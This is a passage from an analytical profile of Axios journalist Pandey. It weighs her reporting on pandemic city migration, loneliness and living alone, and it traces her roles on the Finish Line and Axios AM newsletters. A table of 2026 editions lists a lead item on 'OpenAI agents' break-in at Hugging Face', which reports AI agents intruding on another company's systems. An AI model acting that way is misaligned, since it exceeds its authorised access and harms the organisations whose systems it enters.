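| Metropolitan area | Moves | To the middle of the country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 1.4 million | 37,000 | 2.6% |
| Los Angeles | 1.1 million | 72,000 | 6.5% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 500,000 | 27,000 | 5.4% |

Mark Muro of Brookings, whose automation research Pandey had used in 2019, told her that such moves would not "save the heartland". Richard Florida, who studies cities at the University of Toronto, said the pandemic had only stretched the boundaries of metropolitan areas.

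Pandey described all of these as moves "out of" the metropolitan areas, but also wrote that the vast majority of pandemic moves stayed within them. The totals probably include everyone who changed address, even people who moved a few streets away. She had made a short move herself, from Brooklyn to New Jersey, and on Distributed she called herself part of the exodus from New York, though by Florida's account she had never left. The figures are good evidence that the heartland gained little, but weaker evidence that the big cities lost little, because someone who left New York for the state of Florida would not appear in the third column.

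The restaurant figures are less convincing. Pandey reported that since the start of 2021 restaurant traffic had risen by 192% in the Bay Area, 161% in Los Angeles and 132% in New York, and treated this as a sign of strength. But the cities that had closed down most thoroughly had the most room to rebound. If Bay Area traffic had fallen to a quarter of its normal level, a 192% rise would bring it back to only 73%. Manhattan home sales, at their highest in more than a decade, were a better sign, though some of the sellers may have been leaving the city.

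She included evidence against her conclusion. New York, Los Angeles and Chicago had 4.6% of the country's population and about 13% of its unemployed, and more than 20% of office space was empty in once-busy business districts in New York and San Francisco. On the website, Muro also warned that hybrid work would hurt the low-paid staff of downtown shops and restaurants, while Florida thought business districts could survive as places to socialise. Axios (2021) cut that discussion, the most useful part of the story, from the newsletter.

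### Large cities since 2021

For a few years the recovery looked much as Pandey had described it. In the New York Post's *Everyone got cities wrong* (2025), Florida pointed out that 68 of the 72 largest American cities had grown between July 2023 and June 2024. The next year, growth across big cities fell to 0.31% and the number losing population rose to 32, according to Brookings' *Big city growth slows again* (2026).

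Population growth was weak in the superstar cities. RealPage's *Fastest Growing U.S. Metros in 2025* puts the New York metropolitan area's growth at 0.2% between 2024 and 2025, while Los Angeles shrank by 0.5%. Kiowa County Press' *Southern, midsized cities lead population gains between 2024 and 2025* reported that New York City itself lost people, and that only the Bronx and Staten Island grew. Brookings' *An immigration slowdown led to widespread declines in population growth* lists New York, San Francisco, Boston and Chicago among the areas where growth fell by at least 70% in a year. The main cause was lower immigration, so the slowdown doesn't support earlier predictions that remote work would empty the cities.

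Florida's remark about stretched boundaries has held up best. Since 2020, major metropolitan areas have grown mostly at their outer edges, while many city centres have grown slowly or shrunk, according to the Census Bureau's *Population Gains in Metro Areas Driven Largely by Growth in the Exurbs* (2026). People who commute twice a week may tolerate a longer journey, which would explain this pattern, but cheaper housing would also explain it.

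Population counts can't confirm or refute Pandey's main claim, which was about economic dominance. A city can lose residents and keep its best-paid jobs, especially if the people doing those jobs now live an hour away. The figures do rule out the collapse some experts feared, but they give little evidence that cities became "even stronger".

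## Finish Line, Axios AM and her work since 2022

Pandey's next newsletter, Finish Line, had no particular beat. Axios launched it on 8 March 2022 as a short email for Monday to Thursday evenings (Axios, 2022). Axios told readers that the news was too often "deflating and ephemeral", so Finish Line would offer larger trends, practical tips, and advice from chief executives, inventors, investors and educators. Readers could send in questions, and Axios would answer them or find an outside expert to do so.

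The first lead item, "You're not nuts", argued that most Americans are decent and that the loudest people on Twitter and cable news obscure this. It reported that 75% of people in the United States never tweet and that only about 1% of adults had watched Fox News in prime time on an average weeknight that January. It also reported that 56% of Americans gave to charity during the pandemic, while 21% typically give to politicians and parties.

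Only the charity figure has much to do with decency, since someone who never tweets can still treat people badly. The other two support only the narrower point that people who argue in public are a poor sample of the country. The whole edition was 424 words long and the lead quoted nobody, which was very different from the reporting with three levels of source that Pandey had described a year earlier. The web version has no byline, and her part in that first edition is unclear.

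### Sharing a byline with the founders

Pandey's name was on Finish Line by September 2022. She shared the byline with Allen and VandeHei on *Work anywhere* (Allen, Pandey and VandeHei, 2022), published on 8 September, and *Fighting loneliness* (Allen, Pandey and VandeHei, 2022), published on 25 October. According to the opening line of *Work anywhere*, VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, was "at the helm" that day. He wrote in the lead that Axios would keep letting staff work wherever they chose while other companies tried to reverse such policies. The shared byline therefore shows who was responsible for the newsletter, but not who wrote a given item.

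A year later Pandey may have been writing most of the newsletter. She appeared on an Axios podcast about loneliness with Laurie Santos, a Yale psychologist, and the credits in Axios' *Thursday's podcasts stories* (2023) call her "author of the Axios Finish Line newsletter", without mentioning Allen or VandeHei. It would make sense for her to write more of it than they did, since VandeHei ran the company and Allen had a daily morning newsletter. But podcast credits are brief, and the producers might have had no reason to name people who weren't on the show.

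### Retreats for a remote company

Finish Line returned several times to subjects Pandey had covered before. Axios (2022) led with the future of retreats on 18 May 2022, the day before Axios held its first company-wide retreat since the pandemic began. The company had about 500 employees, and 75% of them had joined after March 2020. Most had never visited an Axios office or met most of their colleagues.

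Axios had decided early in the pandemic to be "remote first, forever", partly because it expected this to help with hiring. The item defended the decision but said that the company had lost some culture and creativity by working remotely, and it cited a study that found people less creative in virtual meetings than in person. Retreats were supposed to make up for this. Pandey had spoken in favor of retreats on Distributed in 2021, but the item has no individual byline, and the only opinion it reports is VandeHei's.

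The item weakens its argument that people need to meet by saying a retreat "doesn't have to be in person" and suggesting virtual golf. If video meetings make people less creative, it's hard to see how a video retreat would fix the problem.

The item also misused a Gallup figure. Before the pandemic, 8% of American office workers were fully remote, and by 2022, 32% "either are remote or want to be". The second number includes people who only wanted to be remote, so comparing the two doesn't show how much remote work had grown. Axios then told employers that a third of their workforce relied on retreats to make friends and absorb company values, although some of those people were presumably still going to the office.

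### How many people are lonely

Loneliness was a regular subject, and Finish Line led with it or a remedy for it in three successive Octobers. Axios (2022) reported that more than one in three Americans were lonely, including 61% of younger people, according to a Harvard study. Axios (2023) reported that one in four people worldwide were lonely, according to Gallup. The following month, the description of Pandey's podcast episode cited the US Surgeon General as saying that about one in two American adults were lonely.

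These numbers cover different populations, but much of the difference between them may come from how lonely people had to feel to be counted. In Gallup's survey, 24% of adults felt very or fairly lonely and another 27% felt a little lonely, so a writer could honestly report that either a quarter or half of the world is lonely.

Pandey had warned on Distributed about survey wording and about leading with a single study. The 2023 item has Gallup's figure in its first sentence, but either of the founders could have written it rather than Pandey.

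Axios (2024) used better evidence in an October item encouraging dinner parties. According to The Atlantic, the hours unmarried Americans spent with others face to face fell by 35% between 2003 and 2022, and teenagers' hours fell by close to 50%. Hours are easier to compare over time than feelings, because people may change what they mean by "lonely". But the period ends in 2022, when some people were still avoiding company because of Covid-19, so part of the decline may have been temporary.

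### Living alone

Pandey edited the 28 December 2023 edition of Axios PM, Allen's afternoon newsletter, and was credited with its lead item (Axios, 2023). She reported that more Americans were living alone in a country built for families, and said this could harm their mental and physical health, especially in old age.

She cited Census Bureau figures that people living alone made up 8% of households in 1940, 18% in 1970 and an estimated 29% by 2022. She connected the rise to a drop of nearly 60% in the marriage rate over 50 years and to many people marrying in their late 30s or later, if at all. More people over 60 also had no living partner, children or siblings, and she expected that trend to continue as fewer people in younger generations had families of their own.

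Pandey introduced these numbers as the share of people living alone, but they are shares of households. A hundred American households contain roughly 250 people, so if 29 of those households have one person each, about 12% of people live alone. The trend she described is real, but it affects far fewer people than a reader would think. Her 2018 newsletter story about Campbellsville had a similar problem.

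The dates also complicate her explanation. The share rose by 10 percentage points in the 30 years before 1970 and by 11 points in the 52 years after, so it was growing faster before the fall in marriage that she cited. Something else must have driven much of the earlier rise. Perhaps more widowed people could afford to keep their own homes, in which case some of the increase was good news.

The most interesting part is about housing, where she returned to writing about cities. Single people in their 20s and 30s might want to live in a city to find company, but city housing was increasingly expensive, a point she credited to CNN. Suburban homes were designed for a family of four. On this view, a shortage of small, affordable homes can isolate people even if they would happily live alone. She didn't estimate how many people are in that position, or quote a housing researcher or anyone who lives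 alone. That is understandable in a few short paragraphs published between Christmas and New Year, but the item is a summary of other people's findings, with much less of her own reporting than the @Work stories.

### Finish Line gets guest hosts

The October 2024 edition still had the old format, with no host and only a copy editor, Amy Stern, named at the top. On 30 January 2025, Daher (2025), another member of the newsroom, introduced herself in *Axios Finish Line* as that night's host and recommended the "errand hang", or doing chores with a friend. Three weeks later, VandeHei (2025) was back in *Axios Finish Line* with a Thursday-night column that used 918 words to answer complaints about how Axios covered Donald Trump.

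By 2026 Natalie Daher was editing the newsletter, and colleagues took turns writing it:

- Fried (2026), in *Axios Finish Line*, described learning to photograph the Winter Olympics in Milan. Ina Fried is Axios's chief technology correspondent.
- Fitzpatrick (2026), in *Axios Finish Line*, wrote about no longer hiding his love of *Star Trek*.
- Mallenbaum (2026), in *Axios Finish Line*, reported on competitive jigsaw puzzling.

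Fried and Fitzpatrick wrote personal essays, whereas the 2022 editions used "we." VandeHei was still contributing in May 2026, when Axios invited chief executives who read Finish Line to join his new weekly newsletter.

It is uncertain when Pandey stopped being a regular author. If the guest hosts replaced her, she probably stopped between late October 2024 and the end of January 2025, but she may have left earlier or kept writing some editions after the hosts arrived. As of November 2026, Axios' *Sign up for free newsletters* still advertised evening insights from Allen, VandeHei and Pandey. This confirms that the three were the newsletter's public faces, but it is poor evidence that she still wrote for it, because companies are often slow to update their sign-up pages.

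### Putting together Axios AM

Pandey's work on Axios AM in 2026 is easier to date because Allen credits whoever helped him at the top of each edition. He thanked her for "orchestrating" *Nightmare AI swarm* (Allen, 2026) and *The face of AI* (Allen, 2026). In *Not too late* (Allen, 2026) and in his 31 October edition, Allen called her the "weekend host". Other journalists wrote the lead item each time:

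| Edition | Credit to Pandey | Subject of the lead item | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 29 August | Orchestrating | OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Zachary Basu |
| Saturday 12 September | Weekend host | The lack of serious efforts to control AI | Jim VandeHei |
| Monday 28 September | Orchestrating | Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic | Ben Berkowitz |
| Saturday 31 October | Weekend host | How to follow the midterm election results | Hans Nichols |

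Allen doesn't define "orchestrating", but the 28 September edition gives a good idea of what it involves. It opened with Berkowitz's lead, followed by an item by Kate Santaliz on the House Speaker's 22-state campaign tour and one by Barak Ravid on talks with Iran. Somebody had to gather these reporters' work, put it in order and fit it into 1,595 words before the email went out that morning. Allen credited Bill Kole separately as editor, so Pandey probably assembled the edition and Kole checked it.

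The Axios PM edition from December 2023 supports this reading. Pandey was credited as editor, and her colleague Carlos Cunha copy edited it. Below her own lead story, she ran a condensed Associated Press report on election security, a few short news items, and a story from Axios's Cleveland newsletter about a TikTok restaurant critic. That looks like the same work under a different name, and it means that by autumn 2026 she had been assembling Allen's newsletters, at least occasionally, for nearly three years.

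"Weekend host" seems to be a more public name for the same job, since the two credits appeared on Saturdays two weeks apart, the first in August. "Host" is a little misleading, because a Finish Line host writes the main item. The Monday credit shows that she sometimes worked on weekday editions too. On other weekdays, Allen thanked Shane Savitsky in *AI's black box* (Allen, 2026), Avery Lotz in *Inside the dinner* (Allen, 2026) and Noah Bressner in *Stop us, please!* (Allen, 2026).

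None of this is evidence of what Pandey thinks about AI. Berkowitz calls Amodei one of the most important people in human history, and VandeHei writes that the chances of the worst outcomes will "explode" if politicians and companies dither. Pandey may have helped to place or shorten both pieces, but the opinions are the writers' own. AI also led the editions that Savitsky and Bressner assembled, so its place at the top had little to do with who put the newsletter together.

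Pandey's latest confirmed credit is from Allen, who again named her as weekend host in the 22 November edition. Bressner's credit came on 2 December, a Wednesday, so it doesn't suggest that Pandey had given up the weekends. "Weekend host" describes a task, and her formal staff title at Axios is unconfirmed.
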